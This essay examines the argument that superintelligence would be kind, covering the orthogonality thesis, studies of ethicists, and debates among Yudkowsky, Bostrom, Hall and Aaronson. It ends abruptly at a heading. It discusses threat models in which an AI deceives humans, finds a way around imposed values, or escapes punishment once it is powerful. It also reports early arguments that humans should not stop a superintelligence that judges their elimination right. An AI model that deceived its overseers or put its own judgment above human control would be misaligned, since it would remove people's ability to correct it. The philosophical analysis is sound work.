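# Does Greater Intelligence Bring Greater Benevolence? The Argument from Human Moral Progress to Kind Superintelligence

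## The argument and what it needs in order to work

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a superintelligence, a mind much more capable than the best human minds in practically every field, would probably be kind. They say that more intelligent and better educated people are on the whole kinder than others, and that societies that learned more also gave up slavery and extended rights to women. If this pattern holds, a superintelligence should be kinder than we are.

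Futurists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and J. Storrs Hall made versions of this argument between 1996 and 2007. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, bases his version on education, which he thinks has improved people's goals as well as their means of reaching them. The argument matters for AI safety because much research in that field concerns the alignment problem, which the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes, roughly, as the task of getting artificial agents to have the goals people intend. If benevolence (caring about the good of others for its own sake) comes with intelligence, this problem gets easier as machines improve. Otherwise, a machine with bad goals becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

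### The inference in five steps

People usually make the argument in a paragraph or an aside, and it looks simpler there than it is. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Among humans, the more intelligent or better educated are kinder.
2. As societies gained knowledge, they became kinder.
3. The gain in intelligence caused the gain in kindness.
4. The same cause operates in any mind.
5. It continues to operate far beyond the human range.

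So a superintelligence would be kinder than we are.

The claim about individuals is the easiest to check. Researchers can compare people's intelligence test scores or years of schooling with their stated attitudes or how they handle money in laboratory experiments. Testing the claim about societies requires historical evidence, such as homicide rates and the dates at which countries abolished slavery. Either claim could be true without the other. A society might become kinder as knowledge accumulates in schools and courts that everybody uses, even if its more intelligent members are no kinder than the rest. Or more intelligent people might be kinder in every generation, with no trend over the centuries.

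The argument survives the loss of either pattern, but it is weaker with only one. The historical pattern shows improvement in a society of millions of people who could argue with and restrain one another, and it isn't obvious that a single machine resembles that. The individual pattern covers only the narrow range of human ability.

Both patterns could hold among people even if the causal claim were false, but they would then give no basis for predictions about AI. Suppose that children who grow up safe and well fed do better on tests and also learn to trust strangers. Test scores and kindness would then go together, but making a machine more intelligent would not make it kinder, since the machine never had that childhood. Evidence on the causal claim comes from comparisons that hold upbringing fixed, and from studies that weigh intelligence against other explanations of moral progress, such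 as wealth or trade.

Evidence from humans cannot establish the claim about any mind. That claim has to be judged by theory about how minds learn values and by the behavior of existing AI systems. Without this premise, the argument would support better schooling for people and perhaps optimism about one kind of machine, a digital copy of a human brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that such a copy might inherit the motives of its original and keep some of them after enhancement, though he warns that copying and upgrading could corrupt them.

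Nobody has observed a mind far beyond the human range, so the last premise is an extrapolation. Studying whether kindness levels off among the ablest people, or whether AI models behave better as they grow more capable, gives only indirect evidence. Aaronson grants, on his critics' behalf, that the gap between a superintelligence and a human genius may be unlike anything in civilisation's experience. If kindness stopped rising at the level of the kindest humans, the conclusion as stated would be false, but most people would still be content. The worry is that the relation between intelligence and kindness could break down or reverse.

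Uncertainty about the premises also compounds. Someone who is 80 percent sure of the causal claim, 80 percent sure that it extends to any mind if it is true, and 80 percent sure that it continues beyond the human range if both of those hold should be about 51 percent sure of all three.

A less visible problem is that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. In the premise about individuals it means either cognitive ability, as measured by intelligence tests relative to other humans, or schooling. In the premise about societies it means a shared stock of knowledge. By the end it has to mean what a superintelligence has a great deal of, which for Bostrom is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. "Kindness" also changes meaning, from survey answers to sharing money to not committing murder. A finding that graduates express more tolerant opinions therefore does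 not show that better planners care more about other people.

### Always, usually, or only in us

"Intelligence brings benevolence" can mean that it always does, in every possible mind; that it tends to, so that most highly intelligent minds would be benevolent; or that it did so in humans. The human evidence supports, at best, the claim about humans. Extending that claim to a tendency among minds in general requires the premises about other minds and about intelligence beyond the human range. The claim that intelligence always brings benevolence looks hopeless on the evidence, because one brilliant and heartless person refutes it. A defender could reply that the person wasn't brilliant enough, but then no human example could count for or against the claim.

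The usual reply to this argument is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in the 2012 paper. According to this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to find good plans, and an agent can look for good plans to achieve any goal. He imagines an AI whose only fundamental aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to fill the universe with paperclips. He allows small exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

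Bostrom also offers an explanation of why people find this hard to accept. All the minds we know well are human, and human minds form a tight cluster in the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet their brains would look nearly identical. This bears on the premise about any mind, since a correlation found among humans may hold only for humans.

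The orthogonality thesis contradicts only the claim that intelligence *always* brings benevolence. In a footnote, Bostrom describes it as a claim about what is logically possible, so it requires only that clever, unkind minds could exist. Intelligent minds could still have a strong tendency to be kind, just as a royal flush is possible even though most poker hands are worthless. Aaronson, for example, accepts that a paperclip superintelligence could exist but denies that one would come about easily.

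People on both sides lose track of the difference between what is possible and what is likely. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on a discussion forum of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), distinguishes three claims: that unfriendly AI is possible, that there is a substantial chance of it, and that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated. It argues that showing unfriendly AI is possible gives almost no information about how likely it is. In a small poll that accompanied the post, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility instead, but a commenter had already partly revealed the point of the poll, so the numbers are only suggestive.

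*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a robotics paper that draws its test cases from science fiction, makes the opposite mistake. It presents its results as a challenge to Bostrom's thesis, arguing that AI approaching general intelligence seems to acquire common sense naturally, which makes the paperclip story unlikely. That may be so, but the thesis is compatible with the story being unlikely, so the result belongs with the evidence about tendencies.

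*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a more interesting objection. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so evolved intelligence is inherently laden with values and separating the two is unrealistic. Even if this is right, benevolence doesn't follow, because the values in question are those that helped the organism survive and flourish, and a tiger has these without being benevolent.

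Defenders of the thesis have one consideration that goes beyond mere possibility. If an agent already has a final goal, replacing it is nearly always a mistake by the standard of that goal, because the agent would stop working towards what it now wants. In a short summary of his own work, the philosopher Leonard Dung compares this to playing in a football team. If you want your team to win, you have a reason not to start wanting something else, since you might end up on the other side. More intelligence would make the agent better at seeing this, so it might never use its learning to correct a bad goal. Bostrom lists exceptions, including an agent whose final goals include becoming compassionate. Humans also seem to revise their deepest aims fairly often, which suggests either that we are not agents of this kind or that the consideration is weaker than it looks.

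The best case these writers discuss for thinking that intelligence tends to bring benevolence comes from the philosopher Peter Railton. He suggests that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethical considerations may share a root. If they do, one could not easily remove the ethics from a highly capable system without damaging the rest. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, concedes that a conclusion like "very likely moral" is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis but goes against its spirit. He then objects that such arguments confuse the ability to work out what is right with the wish to do it.

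### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Moral competence is skill at telling right from wrong and reasoning about it. Moral motivation is the pull to act on what one judges right. A man might keep a library book for two years even though he knows he ought to return it and could explain who loses if he doesn't. He has the competence he needs but too little motivation.

In most people, moral judgment and motivation go together, at least loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), someone who decides that helping a stranger matters more than keeping a promise will ordinarily feel drawn to help the stranger. Philosophers use the word "amoralist" for a person who makes moral judgments but is completely indifferent to them. Dung argues that a superintelligence could be an amoralist. It might write excellent ethics papers and still pursue an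 unrelated goal, such as making paperclips.

Professional ethicists are a natural group to examine because they have practised moral reasoning more than almost anyone. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) summarises a series of studies comparing them with other professors. In one study of fairly obscure philosophy titles in 32 academic libraries, 8.5 percent of the ethics books that were off the shelf were missing or more than a year overdue, against 5.7 percent of the other philosophy books.

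Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey of attitudes and conduct, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), is more telling. It covered 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, against 19 percent of the professors outside philosophy, a gap of 41 points. But 37 percent of the ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, against 45 percent of those professors, a gap of only 8 points. The share was lower among the other philosophers, at 33 percent, than among the ethicists.

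These are mostly self-reports, and "somewhere on the bad side of the scale" may mean only slightly bad. The comparison is also between professors, who presumably differ much more in ethics training than in general intelligence, so it doesn't test whether intelligence makes people kinder. But it does show how much more moral opinions can improve than conduct. Anyone who uses opinion surveys to support the premise about individuals therefore has to show that better opinions come with better conduct.

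Some people expect a superintelligence to be moral because they think that moral truths exist, that a superintelligence would discover them, and that anyone who grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it. This argument doesn't depend on the historical one, so it would be just as strong or weak if educated people had turned out crueller than everyone else.

### Benevolence and cooperation that pays

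A garage mechanic does honest work for a customer who has come in every year for a decade. That could be benevolence, or a sensible way to keep a customer. We can find out by looking at how the mechanic treats a tourist who is passing through and can't tell a good repair from a bad one, because only a mechanic who cares about customers has a reason to treat the tourist well when cheating is safe.

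The standard model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. In the story that gave the game its name, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each of them freedom for confessing while the other stays silent. Experimenters replace the prison terms with points or money. In the version in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

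| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

Suppose you and another player play once and never meet again. If the other player cooperates, you get 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. You score more by defecting in either case, and so does the other player, so you both defect and get 1 point each when you could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

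Now give one player some benevolence. Say she values each of the other's points at a fraction *w* of one of her own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates if *w* is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting 1 + *w*, so a *w* above one quarter is enough. With *w* over two thirds she cooperates whatever the other does. (Strictly, she is then no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because the points have stopped measuring everything she cares about.)

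Intelligence helps a player make these calculations, but it doesn't set *w*. A selfish player who understands the game better will defect more reliably. So if the premise about individuals is right in the sense the argument requires, cleverer people should tend to have a higher *w*, and a single round between strangers is a fairly clean test of this.

Repeated play makes it harder to tell kindness from self-interest. When the same two people meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's defections later, so a far-sighted egoist may cooperate for years. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash replied that this was no evidence against defecting in a game played once. The same caution applies to history. A society whose members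 trade more and fight less may have grown kinder, or its members may have learned that peace serves their interests better.

The difference between self-interested cooperation and benevolence could be very large in a superintelligence. Cooperation is in an agent's interest when the other party has something to offer or can hit back, and a mind much more capable than ours in practically every field might soon need nothing from us and have little to fear. Bostrom describes how self-interest could lead to a firmer commitment. An agent that wants partners to trust it might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let them inspect the change. This gives it a reason to adopt the goal while it still needs their trust.

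## How futurists made the argument, 1996 to 2007

Much of the early debate took place by email. In 1992 Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, which became a meeting point for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The institute held conferences and ran the Extropians mailing list. Bostrom, who took part in the list, writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that it was perhaps more important than the conferences. He says the quality of such discussions varied a great deal, but thinks the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in print. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a browsable archive, counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years.

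Many subscribers expected a "singularity", when machines more intelligent than people would take over technological progress and speed it up beyond our ability to follow. They often called such machines "Powers". Some subscribers also hoped to upload themselves, moving their minds from their brains to computers, so whether the Powers would be kind mattered to them personally.

### The brightest human beings

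In September 1996 a subscriber suggested that a single malicious superintelligence could annihilate humanity within decades. Eric Watt Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, agreed that it could but doubted that it would want to. He thought that humans have a basic bloodlust, but that their desires for things like sex and money usually outweigh it, because violence serves those desires badly in a modern civilisation. He suspected that superintelligence would strengthen this effect. If a mind had many ambitious projects, destroying humanity would get in the way of most of them, and Forste thought that many of the brightest people so far had had many such projects.

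Forste's appeal to human evidence was very impressionistic, since he named no bright people and cited no study. He also said that the effect depends on how much violence is routine in the surrounding society, so peaceful behaviour is partly due to the society rather than to its members' intelligence. He expected the superintelligence to cooperate with humans as a means to its other ends, which is not benevolence. Forste conceded that he might be burying his head in the sand and asked for counterarguments.

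### Powers that would all agree

That November, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, argued for a much stronger conclusion. In a post headed *Survival ethic*, he was sure that "The Powers will be ethical" (Yudkowsky, 1996). He now warns that superintelligence could kill everyone.

When someone called instinct a kind of ethics built into our hardware, Yudkowsky replied that instinct is morality, which he distinguished sharply from ethics. By morality he meant the feelings that evolution gave us, such as self-righteousness and the urge of the young to overthrow the old. He argued that a Power would see that these feelings were absurd and erase them. It would then work out the meaning of life by reasoning and build its motives around the answer. Since every Power would reach the same answer, they would share an ethical system so obvious that they would never have anything to argue about. If human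 life had any true meaning, the Powers would know this at once, and they would upload and improve us.

All of this comes from reason alone, and human history enters only as an example of what a Power would leave behind. Yudkowsky therefore did not need evidence that educated people are kinder, because he thought human kindness and cruelty both came largely from instincts that a Power would delete. His position was also less comforting than it sounds, because he promised good treatment of humans only if our lives have true meaning, and he left it to the Powers to find out whether they do.

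A couple of weeks later, a correspondent whom Yudkowsky quotes without naming argued against him that superintelligence need not bring more sophisticated values, writing that "Our human experience shows us that." The correspondent suggested etching certain values permanently into a new Power. In a reply headed *Trans- vs. Non-human*, Yudkowsky (1996) said that nobody should be able to read the remark about human experience without sensing a possible flaw, but he declined to say what the flaw was.

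He called permanent values the greatest known danger to humanity, worse than nuclear war. He thought a Power's ethics depended on its ability to override its emotions. A single unerasable goal, such as protecting humans, would interfere with the ethics it would otherwise have developed, and leave it with enormous abilities and the emotional maturity of a flatworm. Sooner or later it would look for a way around the restriction and probably find one, and then it might turn on us. Even if the restriction held, we might get a well-meaning dictatorship that nobody could ever challenge.

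The next day Damien Sullivan (1996), another subscriber, made a distinction the others had not, between comparing humans with animals and comparing humans with each other. Humans plainly have a wider range of values than animals, so one might expect beings beyond us to have a wider range still. But Sullivan had seen no evidence that human geniuses have more complex values than other people, and he added that having complex values doesn't imply being ethical.

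I think this is the best short point anyone made in the 1996 exchanges.

 

It also exposes a weakness in any appeal to the gap between humans and animals. That gap is a single case, and it reflects everything that separates people from other animals, including language and long childhoods. Comparisons between people come much closer to isolating intelligence, and Sullivan saw no pattern in them.

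### Wicked geniuses

By December 1998 Yudkowsky's main opponent on the list was Bostrom. Yudkowsky had argued that because nobody knows what the objective morality is, we should bring about the singularity and let wiser minds work it out. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, replied that everybody on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If we already know some simple moral truths, he argued, we can't assume that rushing to the singularity is right whatever the consequences. He was fairly sure that we should wait a year if the delay would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving it.

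Yudkowsky answered that if something really is the moral thing to do, the reasoning that shows this will also bind superintelligent minds. He granted that it would be a serious problem if this were false, but he saw no way to find out except by trying. Bostrom objected that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He allowed that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but said that whether it was moved to act on this would depend on how altruistic it was. So he wanted designers to build strong moral drives into superintelligences, together with a moral system that places great value on human survival.

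The first part of the objection relies on evidence about humans, and it was a serious problem for Yudkowsky because he claimed that *every* Power would be ethical. He could have replied, in line with his 1996 posts, that wicked people act on evolved drives and that a Power would delete its own. Yudkowsky (1998) quoted the objection in his reply, but he attacked Bostrom's remedy and didn't mention the wicked geniuses.

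He asked what would happen if the designers chose the wrong values, or if two of the values conflicted. He imagined a machine with an overly rigid definition of "human" that keeps people alive for billions of years and forbids them even to relieve their boredom. An error in the original values, he argued, will either cancel out or grow as the machine improves itself, and if it grows, nobody can say where the machine will end up. He wanted designers to build an AI that looks for correct answers rather than one that starts with a particular set of answers. He estimated a 1 percent chance that coercing AIs could get us into "paradise" when we would otherwise be exterminated.

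These are good reasons to fear badly chosen values, but not to expect that an AI searching for moral truth would act on what it found, which was the point in dispute. Yudkowsky seems to have felt this himself, since he wrote that he hoped and prayed the machine's path would converge on the right answers.

Bostrom had said that, moral or not, we would want superintelligences to be kind to us. Yudkowsky answered that guaranteeing such kindness would be as immoral as torturing children to death. He thought a superintelligence would do what was right, and that if this left no room for humans, we should not prevent it.

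Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that a superintelligence could work out what we mean by words like "good" and how we intend to apply them, so we needn't define every term perfectly. We must, however, give it a moral system that values our survival and a strong desire to live by that system. If we get this wrong, he wrote, we may be finished. But he thought safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a clause that lets humans overrule the other rules by democratic decision. He would favour our survival even if it were slightly immoral, because we want to survive. He added that the universe has resources to spare and that human life might turn out to have great moral value.

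Five years later, Bostrom made the same distinction between moral ability and motives in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He wrote that a superintelligence would outdo us at ethics "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". If a moral question has a correct answer that we can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence would be more likely to find it. We could even ask it to estimate what we would conclude after thinking for a very long time. But the designers would choose its original motives, which could be anything from serving humanity to making paperclips.

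This argument, too, rests on reason. The phrase "to the extent that" leaves open how much of ethics is a matter of finding things out. Even if all of it were, the machine would know what is right but might not act on it. Bostrom also warned against assuming that artificial minds would resemble human ones, and that warning applies to the human evidence on both sides, including his own examples of wicked geniuses.

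### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of essays about his early errors, which describe an argument from human experience that is missing from his posts of 1996 and 1998. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls that his parents used to tell him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence. He came to think that people who played down intelligence didn't understand it. When somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as another case of someone playing down intelligence.

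He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics, and that intelligence obviously had a great deal to do with ethics, since nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee. He concluded, "Surely, then, superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality."

The evidence for this argument is one teenager's view of himself and a comparison between species. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a creature needs some intelligence to understand why cooperation is hard and what both sides can gain from it. That understanding is a matter of moral competence and does not ensure benevolence, since a swindler has it too.

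A reader of the essay also compared species but drew a grimmer lesson. He imagined a cow in a slaughterhouse thinking the line about supermorality. Humans are far more intelligent than cattle, and cattle have not obviously benefited. Yudkowsky, who by then agreed with the reader's conclusion, answered that his younger self had learned to dismiss criticism because it so often consisted of superficial analogies like this one. But the cow comparison seems to me about as fair as the chimpanzee one.

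Both compare the same high and low abilities, but point in opposite directions because one is about understanding and the other is about treatment.

In a second essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky reconstructs the more formal argument that he had built by 1997. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and suppose that if it has none, every action is worth exactly 0. Then the expected value of an action A is

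*p* × (value of A if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The second term is always zero, so it can never make one action better than another. As long as *p* is above zero, we can act as though life has meaning. Humans have failed for 2,500 years to find that meaning, so we should build a superintelligence to find it for us. Anyone who objects that it would wipe us out must then believe either that wiping us out is right, or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine isn't wrong.

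Yudkowsky later thought this argument had more flaws than he could count. For example, he noticed that the cancellation would work just as well if every action were worth 100, and he took this as a sign that he had been thinking of value as a substance that things contain. But the arithmetic still works, because if all actions are equally good, there is no reason to prefer any of them, whatever their value.

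The serious flaw is in the last step, which leaves out the possibility that the superintelligence wipes us out even though doing so is wrong. Yudkowsky had ruled this out without noticing. He had thought of "should" as inherently motivating, so that any mind that derived a "should" would have to act on it. He had therefore assumed that an argument able to compel every possible mind must be about what humans mean by "right".

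A chain of reasoning could make every mind that followed it start hoarding copper, yet have nothing to do with right and wrong. An amoralist could also see that torturing people for fun is wrong without caring. Bostrom pointed to this gap between moral knowledge and motivation in 1998.

Yudkowsky warns that he doesn't trust his memory of these arguments and that he found his old writings too painful to reread, but the archived texts support his account on the main point. In 1998 he was still describing the ideal AI as a tight chain of pure logic in search of correct answers, and he assumed that finding them would be enough to make it act well. He retracts this assumption. He doesn't say he has since found clever people less moral than he thought, and his public argument had never relied much on their morality.

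### Hall's virtuous machines

J. Storrs Hall relied on human evidence far more than anyone on the mailing list had. His book *Beyond AI* appeared in 2007, and the Lifeboat Foundation, which has him on its scientific advisory board, put chapter 20, *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, online. Hall begins the chapter by warning that an AI without a conscience would be a "superhuman psychopath". He thought it almost certain that somebody would build one, probably within two decades. But he expected about ten years to pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and AIs significantly more capable than people, so many different AIs would exist side by side and no single group would control the outcome.

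Hall then gives his reasons for hope, starting with crime. He asserts, without giving figures, that criminality in humans has a strong negative correlation with IQ, and he dismisses the suave jewel thief as a fiction.

From individuals he moves to nations. Countries where the rule of law has broken down are poor, and Hall backs this up with a World Bank survey from 2006 that divides each country's wealth into natural resources, produced capital such as factories and roads, and intangible capital such as education and trustworthy institutions. These are the amounts per person:

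| Kind of wealth | Poor countries | Middle-income countries | Rich countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural resources | $1,925 | $3,496 | $9,531 |
| Produced capital | $1,174 | $5,347 | $76,193 |
| Intangible capital | $4,434 | $18,773 | $353,339 |
| All wealth | $7,532 | $27,616 | $439,063 |

People in rich countries have about five times as much natural wealth as people in poor ones, but about eighty times as much intangible wealth. Hall reports that roughly half of the intangible wealth in rich countries is people's education and skills, and the other half is the value of institutions. He concludes that lying, cheating and stealing benefit you only in the very short term, and that the smarter you are, the more likely you are to understand this and act on it.

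The survey measures wealth, so it can't show that intelligence made anybody honest. Wealth could be the cause rather than the result, since rich countries can afford good schools and good courts. Hall's conclusion is also about prudence, not benevolence.

Hall's argument depends most on its historical step, which comes later in the chapter. Forty thousand years ago, he writes, people lived in tribes of a few hundred, more or less constantly at war. Our genes have hardly changed since then, yet we now live in relative peace in societies that span a continent, so he infers that the improvement must have come from our ideas. He concludes that "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter." He compares ethics to science, as a stock of wisdom that many people built up over many generations.

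Hall has just said that people's brains are essentially the same, so by "smarter" he must mean that they inherit better ideas. He argues by elimination, but he rules out only genes. Wealth and government also changed over those forty thousand years, and Hall says elsewhere in the chapter that police forces deter wrongdoers better than the thirst for revenge does. A police force is partly an idea, but it also works by catching people. So his evidence fits equally well whether people became kinder or came to live under arrangements that deter violence.

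Hall's last step extends the argument from humans to machines. We carry an animal heritage along with our ideas, but AIs "will be constructed entirely of human ideas." If ideas are what improved us, a mind made only of ideas should be better than we are, provided that its makers choose the best ones. Hall says this should be enough if his analysis is correct. It is seriously doubtful, however, whether human ideas would bring human concern for others with them. He words his conclusion more carefully than this step, writing that our culture's moral advance is "presumptive evidence it could continue" and that AIs stand "a very good chance" of being better moral creatures than we are.

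Hall adds several advantages that have little to do with intelligence. Human babies start out selfish and have to learn to be kind, whereas designers could make AIs that start out nice and learn selfishness only if they need it. Designers could also leave out our deference to rank, which Hall blames for the obedience of the people who gave what they believed were painful electric shocks in Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s. An AI that expects to live indefinitely also has more time in which somebody might discover its crimes. These points may well be right, but most of them concern what builders choose to put in or leave out. They support the claim that we *could* make kind machines, which Bostrom had also believed in 1998, but they don't suggest that machines would become kind just by becoming more intelligent.

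Hall also expects AIs to keep dealing with us because trade would still benefit them, by the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys, and you swap 12 of your widgets for all of his doohickeys. You end up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make on your own. Joe gets 12 widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours.

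So you gain by trading with somebody who is worse than you at everything. But you gain only half an hour, and the example assumes Joe keeps his workshop. A machine that could take over the workshop and run it at its own speed would gain far more by doing so, unless something stopped it or it cared about Joe.

Hall acknowledges much of this himself under the heading "The Bad News". Differences in ability between AIs could be much larger than those between people, and could depend more on who got an early start in acquiring resources. In that case the evolutionary pressure towards reciprocal altruism, the habit of helping those who help you in return, might disappear. He thinks corporate AIs will almost certainly start out self-interested and will probably be aggressive and opportunistic as well. He expects military AIs to have different but equally disturbing motives. Even an AI with an innocent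 goal will want resources for it and will prefer that others not use them for something else.

Hall's answer is to start AIs off with traits that they would have no reason to remove as they improved themselves. These include knowledge of economics and game theory, and the ability to give guarantees that others can trust. Surprisingly, he also includes self-interest, because a community can reward and punish a creature that cares what happens to it. This works among rough equals, but an AI with a large enough early lead would have little to fear from punishment, and Hall doesn't explain what would keep it honest.

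## How the argument has been made since 2008, and the test case of Nazi Germany

In March 2023, Aaronson called the orthogonality thesis a "central linchpin" of the case that superintelligence would end in catastrophe. He was writing on his blog in response to friends in the Bay Area who kept asking why he wasn't more frightened. Aaronson works mainly on quantum computing, but he was spending that year at OpenAI, looking for ways to make its products safer.

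Part of his answer is emotional, as he says himself. Bullies tormented him at school and administrators held him back, and he has since made a point of admiring people cleverer than he is. He felt that people who wanted to shackle or destroy an alien mind for being so clever, before it had harmed anyone, sounded like the bullies. He expects that Yudkowsky could easily list thirty differences between the two cases. But the post also contains an argument that doesn't depend on his experiences at school.

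### What education does to people's goals

Aaronson argues that anyone who thinks education has generally improved people's values can't accept the practical form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that knowledge and goals have nothing to do with each other in practice. If that claim were true, education would make people better at getting what they want without changing what they want, and you would want only people who share your values to be educated. Aaronson agrees that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's bomb, had never learned how to build nuclear weapons. But he thinks that, on the whole, education has widened people's empathy and led them to abolish slavery and emancipate women.

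He offers a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in its place. Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, and in his version intelligence and goals meet at a somewhat smaller one. He says there are people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy and literature and now care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. The paperclip machine of the usual story would know human moral philosophy better than any human, because it would need that knowledge to deceive us, yet it would never use it to question its own goal.

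Aaronson doesn't say how large the angle is, but in statistics, when two traits are drawn as arrows, the cosine of the angle between them is their correlation. A right angle gives a correlation of 0, and an angle of 70 degrees gives about 0.34. Suppose that intelligence and kindness had that correlation among people and that both followed bell curves. Someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence, about one person in 740, would on average be one standard deviation above average in kindness. But about one in seven people at that level of intelligence would still be less kind than the average person. So with a pretty large angle, more intelligent people would still tend to be kinder, but there would be many exceptions, which is more worrying if there will be only a few superintelligences.

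Aaronson answered objections from more than a hundred comments under the post, and he conceded a good deal. He told one commenter that, in his experience, kindliness has no correlation at all with education or intelligence, but he thinks the ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations correlates with both.

That concession weakens his position more than he seems to notice, because the ability to decide well in unfamiliar cases is mostly moral competence. Aaronson's own impression is that, among individuals, intelligence makes no difference to the trait closest to benevolence, so his argument depends mainly on what education did to whole societies.

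### From people to other minds

The argument is valid. If the practical thesis is true, education doesn't improve goals. Education does improve goals, so the practical thesis is false. Whether this succeeds depends on which minds the thesis covers. If the thesis is that intelligence and goals are unrelated in every population of minds, including humans, then a trend among humans refutes it. But someone who fears AI needs only the claim that intelligence and goals will be unrelated in the machines engineers build, and facts about human education don't contradict that claim.

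Joshua Zelinsky, one of the commenters, made this point, writing that one can value education as a means of moral improvement if one thinks that typical human brains respond to it by moving towards values we approve of. This would probably be true of "a very specific brain type". Similarly, exercise makes people stronger because bodies have a mechanism for turning strain into muscle, but driving a car hard doesn't improve its engine, which has no such mechanism.

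It matters a great deal how education might make people kinder. A child who learns that her teasing made a classmate cry may stop because she already minded hurting people and hadn't realised she was doing it. Education could also create concern where there was none. Only this second effect would help with a machine that starts out indifferent to us, and it is hard to distinguish the two effects in the history of schooling because nearly all pupils (psychopaths aside) already had some concern for others. Dung says that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals, which amounts to claiming the second effect.

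Yudkowsky replied to Aaronson in the comments that all the evidence comes from humans, who share most of their emotions and much of their culture, and who tend to reflect on themselves from similar angles. He argued that reflection has several "fixpoints", meaning sets of values that a mind still endorses after thinking them over, and that the one a mind reaches depends on the values it starts with. He didn't claim that a paperclip maximiser would never reflect on its goals. A person who starts with some sympathy and some selfishness might become more sympathetic through reflection, while a machine that starts out valuing paperclips might reflect just as hard and still value them.

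Aaronson answered that his evidence was human because he was only introspecting and blogging, and had no other kind. He is much more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about what anyone can learn about future AI just by thinking about it. He also said that he expects superintelligences to resemble GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT, and to learn about the world and about what they ought to do "as part of the same package". This is a better argument than the one about schools, but it is a separate one, because the reason to expect decent machines is how developers train them. It would be just as strong if education had never improved anyone.

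Aaronson's optimism is modest. He gave a probability of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI will play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it will play a central role in saving humanity. A commenter named dankane asked how human analogies could make him confident about machines. Aaronson said he was far from confident, and that the analogies only lowered his estimate of the danger to the point where he could not say how it compared with the hope. The commenter pointed out that one species in which intelligence and goals seem to go together doesn't justify confidence near 98 percent.

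Aaronson's optimism is also only partly about kindness to us. He wrote that if AIs become a rival to humanity, he doesn't yet know whether he would take the humans' side. When another commenter pressed him, he asked whether he shouldn't want to stop existing if a mind that understood literally everything concluded that he should. Yudkowsky took a similar view in 1998, when he objected to any guarantee that superintelligences would be kind to humans.

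### Whose side the scientists were on

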